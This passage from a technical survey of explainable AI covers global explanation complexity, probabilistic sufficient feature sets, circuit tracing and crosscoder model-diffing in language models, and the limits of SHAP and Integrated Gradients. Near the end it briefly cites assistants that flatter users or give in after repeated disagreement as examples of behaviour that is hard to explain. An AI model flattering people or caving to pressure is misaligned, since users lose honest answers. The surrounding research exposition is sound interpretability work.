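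A user can choose an unusual order of preference, such as one that disregards a feature like gender when comparing explanations. A user can also combine conditions, for example by requesting a set of values that two applicants share and that is sufficient for approval. For (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1), the answer is "$x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$". For (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), no such set exists because the model approves them for different reasons. They share only their income, which does not guarantee approval on its own. A user who already has one explanation can also request another that does not contain it.

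### Questions outside these languages

ExplAIner and Opt-FOIL apply to one model with yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no answer. Arenas and colleagues propose future work on features with more than two values, models with several classes, and rankings of several explanations.

Other limits prevent users from asking many behavioural questions. The vocabulary cannot assign weights to inputs, so users cannot ask what a model relies on for most ships, or why group A has a higher approval rate than group B. It does not include correct labels, so users cannot single out the model's errors. Each query concerns one model, so users cannot directly ask how two models differ.

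Changing the model helps with some of these. "The score for 'sports car' is higher than the score for 'convertible'" and "models A and B disagree" are both yes-or-no functions of the input, so a user can query either one as if it were the model. If A and B are decision trees, the check for $\text{AllPos}$ stays fast, because one can go through pairs of leaves. This doesn't help with errors, because people have labelled only some inputs and no formula gives the correct label for the rest.

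Few users will want to write logical formulas. GLARE, a 2026 system, uses 24 templates to turn English questions into database queries over stored global explanations. The templates limit what a user can ask, and the answers can be no better than the stored explanations.

### When the global question is easier

Bassan and colleagues compared how hard it is to compute a local explanation, which covers one prediction, and a global explanation, which holds for every input. They did this for decision trees, neural networks and linear models (which output yes if a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold). In the table, "fast" means that the time grows polynomially with the size of the model, "search" means that the problem is as hard as SAT or its complement, and "nested" means a search within a search. Each cell gives the local difficulty and then the global one.

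| Task | Decision tree | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a set is sufficient | fast / fast | search / search | fast / search |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | search / fast | nested / search | fast / search |
| Check that a feature is redundant | search / fast | nested / search | search / search |
| Check that a feature is necessary | fast / fast | fast / search | fast / fast |

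A feature is redundant if no minimal sufficient set contains it, and necessary if every sufficient set does. It is globally redundant or globally necessary if the corresponding condition holds at every input.

For decision trees and neural networks, finding the smallest sufficient set of features is easier globally than locally, because there is only one minimal set globally, while a single prediction can have an enormous number of them. For example, if a model takes a majority vote of 21 features and all of them are 1, any 11 of them guarantee the result, which gives 352,716 minimal sets.

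To prove this, suppose $S_1$ and $S_2$ are both sufficient at every input, and let $x$ and $z$ be two inputs that agree on the features the sets have in common. Let $y$ be the input that has the values of $x$ on $S_1$ and the values of $z$ everywhere else. It agrees with $x$ on $S_1$, so $f(y) = f(x)$. It also agrees with $z$ on $S_2$, so $f(y) = f(z)$. Hence $f(x) = f(z)$, so the common features are sufficient by themselves. Two different minimal sets therefore cannot exist. A program can find the minimal set by starting with all features and discarding, in any order, each one whose removal leaves a sufficient set.

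However, the global answer is much less informative. The unique minimal set consists of every feature that affects the output for at least one input. For the lender, this is all three features, and it would still be all three if the model were $x_1 \vee x_2 \vee x_3$. The list of conditions such as "$x_1=1$ and $x_2=1$" distinguishes the two models, but it can be very long. For the majority vote, it contains 352,716 conditions for a yes alone.

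Linear models show the opposite pattern. For one input, each feature's contribution to the sum is known, so a program can select the features that most favour the answer, largest first, until the rest can't reverse it. A global set of features has to work for every input, including those whose sums are close to the threshold. Checking whether such inputs exist means checking whether some of the weights add up to nearly a given number, which is a well-known hard problem. The result fits an older intuition that a linear model's weights help to explain its individual decisions but not necessarily its overall behaviour.

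Necessity in neural networks is another case where the local question is easier. A feature is necessary for one prediction exactly when changing that feature alone changes the output. With yes-or-no features, checking this takes two runs of the network.

### Allowing exceptions

A set that must be sufficient without exception will often include nearly every feature. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, study a more lenient version. It fixes the features in $S$, draws the rest at random from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and requires the output to stay the same with at least a certain probability $\delta$. The global version averages this probability over inputs:

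$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big(f(z) = f(x) \,\big|\, z_S = x_S\big)\Big] \geq \delta$$

The lender's model gives the following values if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common.

| Features fixed | For applicant (1, 1, 0) | Average over applicants |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| income | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| income, guarantor | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| income, home | 1 | 0.88 |
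| all three | 1 | 1 |

If $\delta$ is 0.8, income alone is a global explanation. The exact version required all three features.

The table also shows why the local problem is hard. For applicant (1, 1, 0), fixing the guarantor as well as the income lowers the probability from 0.75 to 0.50, because without a guarantor the answer depends entirely on the home. But fixing another feature never lowers the average over all applicants. Fixing features sorts applicants into groups. If a share $p$ of a group gets a yes, two random members get the same answer with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and splitting a group never lowers the average of this quantity.

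Because of this, a program can find a minimal global set by starting with all features and discarding one at a time as long as $v(S)$ stays at or above $\delta$. For local sets, the same procedure can miss a smaller set, just as the concept searches could when monotonicity did not hold.

Bassan and colleagues prove that this separates the two problems for several kinds of model, under different assumptions. For decision trees, a program can find a minimal global set in polynomial time if it can compute $v(S)$ quickly, which it can when the features are independent. The local problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. The same contrast holds for neural networks and ensembles of trees if $\mathcal{D}$ is a fixed dataset. In both results, "minimal" means only that no smaller set inside it passes. Lenient global sets are no longer unique, and a model can have exponentially many.

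Finding the smallest set is harder. If the features in the dataset are also independent of one another, a simple algorithm that adds features one at a time finds a global set whose size is within a bounded factor of the smallest. For contrastive sets, that factor grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. For a single prediction, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within any bounded factor of the smallest unless P = NP, even if the dataset contains only one input.

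The result for neural networks is weaker than it sounds. If $\mathcal{D}$ is a fixed dataset, the program needs only the network's answers for the items in it, so it would run on a network of any size but would not test how the network responds to inputs outside the dataset. Suppose no two applicants in the dataset have the same income. Fixing the income then leaves only the original applicant to draw, so the output stays the same with probability 1, and income would count as a perfect explanation even if the network ignored it.

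### Searching a black box for a few features

In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) similarly object that fixed datasets cover a tiny part of the possible inputs when there are many features. They assume that every combination of feature values can occur and that the features are independent. The user sets a maximum number of features $k$, and the program searches for the set of at most $k$ features with the highest $v(S)$. The program only needs to run the model on inputs it selects, so the model can be a black box.

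The method codes the answers as $+1$ and $-1$ and writes the model as a weighted sum of terms, each of which involves certain features. The squares of the weights add up to 1. If $W_S$ is the part of this total that comes from terms involving only features in $S$, then

$$v(S) = \frac{1 + W_S}{2}$$

In the lender's model, the constant term contributes 1/16 and the term for income contributes 9/16, so income alone has $W_S = 5/8$ and $v(S) = 0.81$, as in the table. The program therefore has to find the terms with large weights. It estimates the total weight of a group of terms at once, discards groups with small totals and divides the others further. Finally, it drops features with little influence and tries all sets of up to $k$ of the remaining features.

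Koriche and Bounia prove that the result is within a chosen distance $\epsilon$ of the best possible with high probability. The running time grows polynomially with the number of features, but roughly exponentially with $k$. The corresponding local problem is much harder. Earlier work had shown that, under standard assumptions, good approximations are ruled out for a single prediction of a neural network or decision tree.

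They compared their new method with a greedy one that adds the most helpful feature at each step. On artificial models where several features matter only in combination, the greedy method usually picked a distracting feature and then stopped, because no other single feature improved the result. The new method found the right set in all 40 runs. The difference was smaller for networks trained on real data from nine public datasets, where the new method found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211. When either method missed the best set, the one it chose was nearly as good.

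Three features give a readable but rough summary of two networks. For a network that classifies positions in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), the best three features were whether X held the centre, the top left corner and the bottom left corner. Two random boards that agree on all three still get different answers 33% of the time. For a network that assesses credit risk, the best three were the status of the checking account, the length of the loan and the amount of savings. Two random inputs that agree on those get different answers 25% of the time.

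The experiments also show that such guarantees are far from usable on large networks. The networks had one hidden layer of 100 units and 8 to 20 features, each reduced to two values. Finding the best five features took 4 to 41 minutes on the five datasets for which Koriche and Bounia give detailed results, while the greedy method took a fraction of a second. The experiments used a hundredth of the samples the proof requires and set $\epsilon$ to 0.35. This guarantee is loose, because even an empty set is never more than 0.5 from perfect, but the actual results were much closer to the best possible.

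With about 60 features, a run takes several hours and the guarantee becomes trivial, because fixing any small set of features is at most $\epsilon$ better than fixing none. Even the concept vocabularies of Canizales and colleagues were larger than that, and a photograph has many thousands of pixels.

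## Behavioural questions about language models

A language model takes text and scores every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next or fill a blank. It is therefore a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, and explaining its behaviour still requires choosing inputs, a quantity and units. The inputs are prompts, and a common quantity is one word's score minus another's.

The units are parts of a transformer, the design used in nearly all current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text and updates the lists layer by layer. Attention heads copy information from one position to another, and blocks of neurons process each position separately. Skip connections carry every list forward unchanged, so the heads and blocks only add to the lists.

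### Why "is" rather than "are"

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, asked a comparative question about BERT, a language model from 2018 that fills in blanks. They wanted to know why it completes "she ___ happy" with "is" rather than "are", so their quantity was

$$q = S_{\text{is}} - S_{\text{are}}$$

They averaged gradients along the straight line from a baseline to the sentence, as Integrated Gradients does. The baseline replaced each word with the model's own symbol for a blank.

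The influence of a unit at a slice shows how much the unit matters, but not where its information came from or where it goes next. Lu and colleagues therefore measured influence along paths from a word to the output. By the chain rule, the influence along a path is the product of the derivatives of each node with respect to the one before it. If a small increase in a word's number raises a middle node by twice as much, and a small increase in that node raises $q$ by half as much, the influence along that path is $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. The influences along all paths add up to the word's total influence.

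A sentence of ten words has at least $10^{11}$ paths through the model's heads and skip connections, too many to list. A greedy search starts with all the paths from one word to the output. It picks the position in the first layer that carries the most influence, then does the same in each later layer. Finally, it chooses one attention head or the skip connection for each step. The search can miss the best path.

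Three quarters of the steps on the selected paths were skip connections. In sentences like "The farmer that the parents love ___ tall", information about whether the subject is singular stayed at the subject's position until the last layer, where one attention head moved it to the blank. Attention weights, which many researchers had used to explain transformers, measure how strongly each head draws on each position but leave out the skip connections.

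Some paths suggested that BERT chose the correct verb for the wrong reason. When the subject was singular, the word "that" affected the output through the same path as the subject and raised the score for "is", as if it were a singular pronoun. "Love" and "hate" also behaved somewhat like singular nouns, but "like" did so less. In sentences with a singular subject and a plural noun between the subject and the verb, accuracy was 99% or more with "love" or "hate" and 82% with "like". Lu and colleagues treat these readings as speculation that needs more quantitative support.

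To test the paths, they kept only the positions in each layer that were on a path and set the rest to zero. The alternatives in the table keep the same number of positions.

| Positions kept | "is" or "are" | Reflexive pronouns, singular or plural | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (full model) | 96% | 83% | 92% |
| On the selected paths | 96% | 98% | 97% |
| Highest conductance in each layer | 93% | 71% | 94% |
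| Highest influence in each layer | 66% | 68% | 49% |
| Highest attention weights | 61% | 56% | 47% |
| Random | 55% | 55% | 52% |

The reduced model probably beats the full one because the test keeps paths only from words that push towards the correct answer, and so uses the correct answer to decide what to remove. Comparing the alternatives with one another is fairer, and conductance again predicts the effect of removing units better than influence does.

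These explanations each cover a single sentence. To generalise, Lu and colleagues made them comparable by building 1,000 sentences per task from fixed templates, so that the subject always stood in the same place. They then measured how often each node appeared on the selected paths. Paths from the subject varied little between sentences, while paths from unimportant positions such as the full stop varied a lot. BERT also favoured the correct word more strongly on tasks where its paths were more consistent, though this comparison covers only six grammatical tasks.

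### Swapping activations between two prompts

Activation patching tests a component by replacing its activation with one from another prompt. Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to". A good model continues with "Mary". A corrupted version changes the second "John" to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the corrupted prompt again, replaces one head's activation with its value from the clean run, and lets the model compute the rest from there.

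Let $D$ be the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John". The share of the behaviour that the head restores is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If $D$ is 3 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 1 after patching, the head restores two thirds of the difference. Patching a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour. To test whether the component is necessary for it, a corrupted activation is put into the clean run.

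The corrupted prompt serves as a baseline and determines which question is being asked. Both prompts mention a store and a bottle, so a head that only handles those words is not counted as important. Replacing activations with zeros or averages, rather than with activations from the corrupted prompt, can give a different answer for the same model and task.

Kevin Wang and co-workers used this task, known as indirect object identification, in one of the best-known early studies, published in 2023. They worked backwards from the output of GPT-2 Small, testing heads by hand, and found a circuit, a small part of the network that carries out the task. They used the score difference to check how much of the behaviour the circuit reproduced. They also found backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the main ones, so an important head can look unimportant in a test that removes only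 that head.

Their distribution of interest was a set of template prompts with different names, places and objects. Results averaged over such a set can hide failures on individual prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 test in which this circuit failed systematically on some ordinary inputs. It also cites other work in which many published circuits failed strict tests of whether they were both sufficient and necessary.

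### When the prompts change

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) returned to the same task and traced a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method works backwards from the heads that directly affect the answer. For each head, it removes signals from earlier components until the head's attention to a particular word falls below a threshold, which identifies the components that cause that attention. The method needs only one run of the model per prompt and no corrupted version of the prompt.

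The prompts combined 15 wordings with two orders of the names. The correct answer is the second name in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", but the first name in "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to". Franco and colleagues grouped the circuits by how many connections they shared, much as SpRAy groups heat maps. GPT-2 Small's circuits formed two groups, one for each order of the names. The circuits of Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, formed many smaller groups according to the prompts' wording.

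One of GPT-2's heads copied the answer to the output whether it was the first or second name, but the signals the head received differed. When the answer was the second name, four earlier heads marked it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer came first, the signals were about more general patterns of repetition. These descriptions are tentative. In a statistical test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 Small matched their description better than chance, compared with only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, a larger model.

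Two circuits with different connections may compute the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this on a copying task. The model sees a random sequence of words, then the start of the same sequence again, and has to give the word that came next the first time. They used rare words in some prompts and common words in others, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

The circuits for rare and common words differed, and those for rare words were larger. But connections found only with rare words also helped on common words, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most conditions achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeating the search on new samples of equally common words gave different circuits. The search removes connections one at a time and stops when any further removal would change the output too much. If two connections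 have the same effect, small differences in the data can determine which one remains.

Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small models to copy after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six models that used separate components for these two rules, the tests detected differences in both the structure and function of the circuits. A smaller experiment with "is" and "are" gave the same result as the copying task. The analysis did not separate word positions or features inside a component, so it could have missed differences at that level.

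The two studies are compatible, because changing how common the words are leaves the task the same, while swapping the names changes which clues identify the answer. But Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one group works on the other group's prompts, which would be the most direct test of whether GPT-2 has two mechanisms. Such a test has to keep only the circuit's own connections. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each selected component, which Bayat Makou and colleagues found can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

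### An attribution graph for one prompt

Attention heads and whole blocks of neurons take part in many unrelated tasks, and single neurons often have several meanings. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore used learned features as their units of analysis. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with millions of features, each of which reads from one layer and can contribute to all later ones. When these features replaced the neurons in an 18-layer model, its most likely next word stayed the same on about half of the test prompts.

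To explain one prompt more accurately, Ameisen and colleagues add the transcoder's errors back in and freeze the attention patterns. The modified model then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and every direct effect of one feature on another is linear. A user supplies a prompt and an output word, and gets an attribution graph, in which the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the strength

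$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the effect of one unit of $s$ on the input of $t$. These are attributions rather than influences, and the incoming connections of a feature add up to its total input. The graph also includes the prompt's words, the possible output words and nodes for the transcoder's errors. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.

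Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph led from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from these and "capital" to "Austin". It also contained a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and switched on features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, because the researchers made the change in the original model.

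A graph applies to only one prompt, because its errors and frozen attention patterns change with the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, but they cannot guarantee that it operates elsewhere. They report that graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic says that even on short, simple prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

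Because attention is frozen, the graphs also don't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model selected 1945 as the correct answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns as interactions between features.

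Another gap affects comparative questions. A graph normally shows only active features, but a model may answer a question because something has switched off its "can't answer" features. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, Michael Batkin. Why the model answers about Jordan but not about Batkin is a congruent question, and a single graph could not have answered it.

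### Combining graphs and reading the weights

Many studies still build a separate circuit for each prompt, as *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) does. Counting which features recur across prompts could give a broader explanation, but features are often too specific for this. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. This is an example of feature splitting, which tended to be worse in larger transcoders. The researchers group similar features by hand, which makes a graph readable but harder to compare with others. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this labour.

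*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains the output of a probe, a linear classifier that detects a concept such as toxicity in the model's activations, rather than the score of a word. It pools graphs from 100 prompts per concept. The graphs shared a core but differed at the periphery. The features that best predicted the probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature, which is a weak baseline because most features are inactive on most prompts. The effect was strongest for toxicity and sentiment, where a few features for particular words recurred, so part of the core may reflect words that the prompts had in common.

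Automation can also help researchers search through many graphs without merging them. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a test with 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. A language model rated how interesting the labelled graphs were, and the researchers examined the top ten and found two interesting. In one, the snippet described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork of the Flathead River". Features for rivers were active before the model had mentioned any river. This method is useful for finding hypotheses, but ten graphs chosen for their interest cannot show how often a mechanism occurs.

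One can also skip the prompts and read the connections between features from the model's weights, which are the same for every input. Ameisen and colleagues found most of these connections hard to interpret. Two features may have a strong connection by accident, and this does no harm if they are never active together. To filter out such accidents, the researchers multiply each weight $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ by a factor that depends on how often the two are active together:

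$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

This made many more of the strongest connections interpretable. But the averages are taken over a collection of texts, so the result again depends on a distribution of interest. The factor also hides inhibition, because if one feature always keeps another switched off, the two are never active together and the adjusted weight is zero.

Reading the weights worked best for a narrow behaviour. The researchers took all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features that were active on at least ten. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 promoted answers that end in 5. This resembles an answer to a behavioural question because it covers every input, but few behaviours have inputs that anyone can list in full.

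*Circuit Insights* (2025) compares connections in a model's weights with those in a graph for the prompt "The team completed all". Two strong connections to one feature appeared in both, while other connections in the graph depended on the preceding words. The words with the strongest direct connections to that feature in the weights were essentially random, such as "Penh" and "Gaulle". One prompt is little evidence, but the comparison suggests using the weights to find connections that might generalise and graphs to check whether the model uses them.

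### Comparing two models

A company that fine-tunes a model, for example to turn it into a chat assistant, may want to know what else the training changed. Comparing two separately trained sets of features is difficult because the sets do not match. A crosscoder solves this by learning one set of features for both models. It reads the activations $x^A$ and $x^B$ of the two models on the same text, converts them into one list of features $a$, and reconstructs each model's activations from that list:

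$$a = \sigma\big(W_e^A x^A + W_e^B x^B\big), \qquad \hat{x}^A = W_d^A a, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W_d^B a$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that leaves most features at zero. Each feature has one direction in model A and another in model B. If both directions have a substantial length, the models share the feature. If one of them has a length near zero, the feature appears to belong only to the other model.

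*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) identifies two ways in which this appearance can be false. Both come from the penalty that early crosscoders used to keep features sparse:

$$\lambda \sum_i a_i\big(\lVert d_i^A \rVert + \lVert d_i^B \rVert\big)$$

where $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$ are the two directions of feature $i$.

The first fault is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has activation 1, a direction of length 1 in the fine-tuned model and one of length 0.1 in the original. Setting the shorter direction to zero adds 0.01 to the squared reconstruction error but, with $\lambda = 0.5$, reduces the penalty by 0.05. The crosscoder therefore drops the direction, and a feature that both models use looks like a product of fine-tuning.

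The other fault, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents a shared concept with different features for each model. If both models represent apologies equally strongly, one shared feature with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of $2\lambda$ at activation 1. Two separate features, one for each model, have the same total penalty, so the penalty does not favour the shared feature. An analyst may then conclude that the fine-tuned model has learned a new concept.

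Newer crosscoders limit the number of active features instead of penalising their size. Splitting a shared feature in two then uses two places instead of one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which studies models fine-tuned for a narrow purpose, uses this limit to avoid both faults. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares versions of one model saved during training, but the crosscoders it reports were trained with the older penalty. A feature that seems to emerge late in such a comparison therefore needs a separate check.

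Recent work also compares models with different origins. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS 20B with a DeepSeek model. Each crosscoder was trained on 100 million pairs of activations from web pages and chats. A language model described the features, and the researchers tested those that seemed relevant to behaviour by steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations and observing how the output changes.

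Steering matters because a crosscoder learns to reconstruct activations and has no quantity of interest, so a feature found in only one model may have no effect on what that model writes. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its neurons for each word. The crosscoder accounted for about 87% of the variation in the activations and found far fewer features specific to the mixture-of-experts model than to the ordinary one. The paper leaves the meaning of those features to future work, so it does not yet link the difference in number to a difference in behaviour.

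### One list of concepts for every model

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose setting the terms of the explanation before training. They argue that explanations made after training depend on which model the training happened to produce. Two equally accurate models can have contradictory explanations for the same input, and sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts find different features.

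Their model, Steerling-8B, learns from text labelled with a library of over 33,000 concepts. A layer just before the output splits the score of each word $y$ into contributions from the concepts and a remainder:

$$S_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

The model also trains on text with some words masked, so a mask can serve as a baseline for measuring the effect of a missing word without giving the model a kind of input that was absent from its training.

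Madsen and colleagues would keep the library, the baseline and the split the same in every training run. For two such models A and B, the difference between their scores for a word is then

$$S_y^A - S_y^B = \sum_c \big(\phi_c^A(y) - \phi_c^B(y)\big) + \rho^A(y) - \rho^B(y)$$

If B had a much higher score for "sorry", a user could see which named concepts accounted for the difference. Averaging over a set of prompts would let the user compare the models' behaviour on that set without matching their internal units.

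The main weakness is that a concept with the same name in both models may not have the same meaning. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. If this happened in only one of the models, the comparison would be misleading even though its arithmetic was exact. A large remainder would also leave much of the difference unexplained. The method works only for models trained this way, so it cannot compare two models that a user already has. The loss of ability seems moderate. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times more computation.

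### Traits and long conversations

Users also ask about a language model's general behaviour, rather than about a particular word. A company may want to know why its assistant flatters people, or why it gives in after a user disagrees with it several times. None of these methods yet answers such questions, for reasons that involve all three choices.

The first difficulty is choosing a quantity to explain. Flattery can take thousands of forms, so the score of one word, or the difference between the scores of two, captures little of it. A researcher could have a judge rate whole replies for flattery and use the average rating. But the model writes a reply by choosing one word at a time, and these choices are discrete, so ordinary gradients cannot pass from the rating back to the model's units. Patching or steering would still work, but would require generating and rating many replies for every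 unit tested. The graphs for toxicity avoid this problem by explaining a probe, but they show how the model represents toxicity internally, not how often it writes toxic replies.

In a long conversation, the inputs are not fixed either, because each prompt contains the model's earlier replies. Switching off a feature in the first reply therefore changes what the user and the model write afterwards. An explanation of the tenth reply alone takes the first nine as given, although the tendency may have begun in one of those. Attribution graphs also grow with the length of the text, and current studies mostly use short prompts. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, an online account of one method for grouping features, presents evidence only from short factual prompts and makes no immediate claim about long chains of reasoning.

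Features are difficult to use as units for explaining a trait because a trait has to be recognisable in different contexts. If no single feature was active on all twelve prompts that lead to "during", a single feature for flattery across recipes, poems and medical advice seems even less likely. Fine-tuning often introduces flattery, and crosscoders could help find candidate features that it added. A researcher would still have to show that those features cause the flattery across many conversations. It may be possible to forecast how often a model will flatter its users without knowing which features are responsible, but a forecast would not explain why the model does it.

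## Testing whether an explanation predicts behaviour

An applicant who sees an attribution of +2 for her income will probably conclude that a higher income would raise her score further. A doctor who sees an attribution of zero for a watermark on an X-ray will conclude that the network ignores watermarks. Both conclusions go beyond the explanation because they are predictions about how the network would respond to a changed input. Anyone can test them by changing the input and running the network again.

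Bilodeau and colleagues studied whether attributions justify predictions of this kind. They cite Ruishan Liu and co-workers, who studied cancer trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for models as flexible as neural networks, such a conclusion can be no more reliable than a guess.

### The impossibility theorem

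Suppose a reader has to choose between two claims about a feature near an input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls". She sees only the attribution and may use any rule to decide, including one that involves chance. The rule's specificity is the lowest probability with which it accepts the first claim, over all models for which that claim is true. Its sensitivity is the same for the second claim. A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Tossing a coin scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "rises" scores 1 and 0, so every rule that ignores the attribution has a total of 1. The theorem states that no rule based on the attribution can guarantee more:

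$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \leq 1$$

It applies to every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

The theorem assumes that the feature varies continuously around the input and that the baseline includes some values outside the range the reader is asking about, as a black image or a training set usually does. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Large enough networks with rectifiers meet this last condition. Weighted sums don't, and a reader who knows the baseline can usually work out a feature's weight in the sum from its attribution.

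### Two opposite models with the same attribution

A small example shows how the proof works. Take one feature with the value 0, a baseline of 3, and a reader who wants to know what happens between −1 and 1. Consider the models

$$f_{\text{up}}(x) = x - 1.5\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad f_{\text{down}}(x) = -f_{\text{up}}(x)$$

Between −1 and 1, the first model rises steadily and the second falls steadily. Beyond 1 they bend back, and both output 0 at the baseline, as they do at the input. With one feature, completeness fixes the attribution as $f(0) - f(3)$, which is 0 for both models. A model that always outputs 0 gets the same attribution, so a reader can't use it to tell the three models apart.

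The general proof changes the model outside the range in question until its average output over the baseline gives the desired attribution. The same method works in reverse. A model that equals $x$ up to 1 and then drops to −5 at the baseline gets an attribution of 5, although it behaves exactly like $f_{\text{up}}$ near the input. If there are other features, the constructed model ignores them, and by linearity they do not affect the result.

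The gradient at 0 is 1 for the rising model, −1 for the falling one and 0 for the constant one. The gradient distinguishes the models because it does not depend on the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can reliably show whether an output is sensitive to a feature if the changes are small enough. The changes must stay within a range where the network is nearly a straight line, and the size of that range depends on the network.

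### When the sign of an attribution misleads

The theorem is about the worst case, and training may rarely produce models like these. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied a family of very simple models, one of which is

$$f(x) = ax^2 - x$$

They draw $a$ at random from a standard normal distribution and explain the output at $x = 1$. Suppose the baseline has a mean of 0 and a mean square of 0.75. The average output over the baseline is then $0.75a$, so

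$$\text{attribution} = (a - 1) - 0.75a = 0.25a - 1, \qquad \text{slope} = 2a - 1$$

If $a = 2$, the attribution is −0.5 but the slope is 3. The attribution is negative because the output, 1, is below the baseline average of 1.5. A reader who concludes that raising $x$ would lower the output would be wrong. The attribution and slope have opposite signs whenever $a$ is between 0.5 and 4, which happens in about 31% of draws.

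A reader who trusted the sign would be right in the other 69% of draws, but the attribution is negative in almost every draw, so she would do just as well by always answering "the output falls". If she knows the formula for the family, she can calculate the slope from the attribution, as 8 times the attribution plus 7. The errors in this family therefore come from the usual way of reading the attribution, whereas no way of reading it can help for the rich families in the theorem.

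The error rate also depends on the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues state that the signs disagree at least a quarter of the time, but they prove this only for a baseline mean of 0 and leave that condition out of the statement. With a mean of 0.8 and the same mean square, the attribution would be $0.25a - 0.2$, and the signs would disagree in only about 10% of draws.

### Tests on trained networks

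Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight real datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as wine, credit approval and chess, and three were standard image collections. For 20 test inputs per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the output.

They then used the attributions to predict the results of two tasks. The first was recourse, which means finding a change that would improve a person's outcome. Here they predicted whether raising or lowering the feature would give the higher average output. The second was detecting spurious features, where they predicted whether the output would vary more than in 80% of comparison cases.

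SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost all experiments. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of average values than with one of minimum values. Plain gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad did much better than chance, but only on some tables. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, so it is an example of distributional influence.

Every method performed close to chance on the image collections. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tables were simpler, so that a gradient remained accurate over more of the range. The image test was also severe because each feature was a single pixel. People usually draw conclusions about whole regions from a heat map, and the experiment did not test those conclusions.

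### From one input to a class

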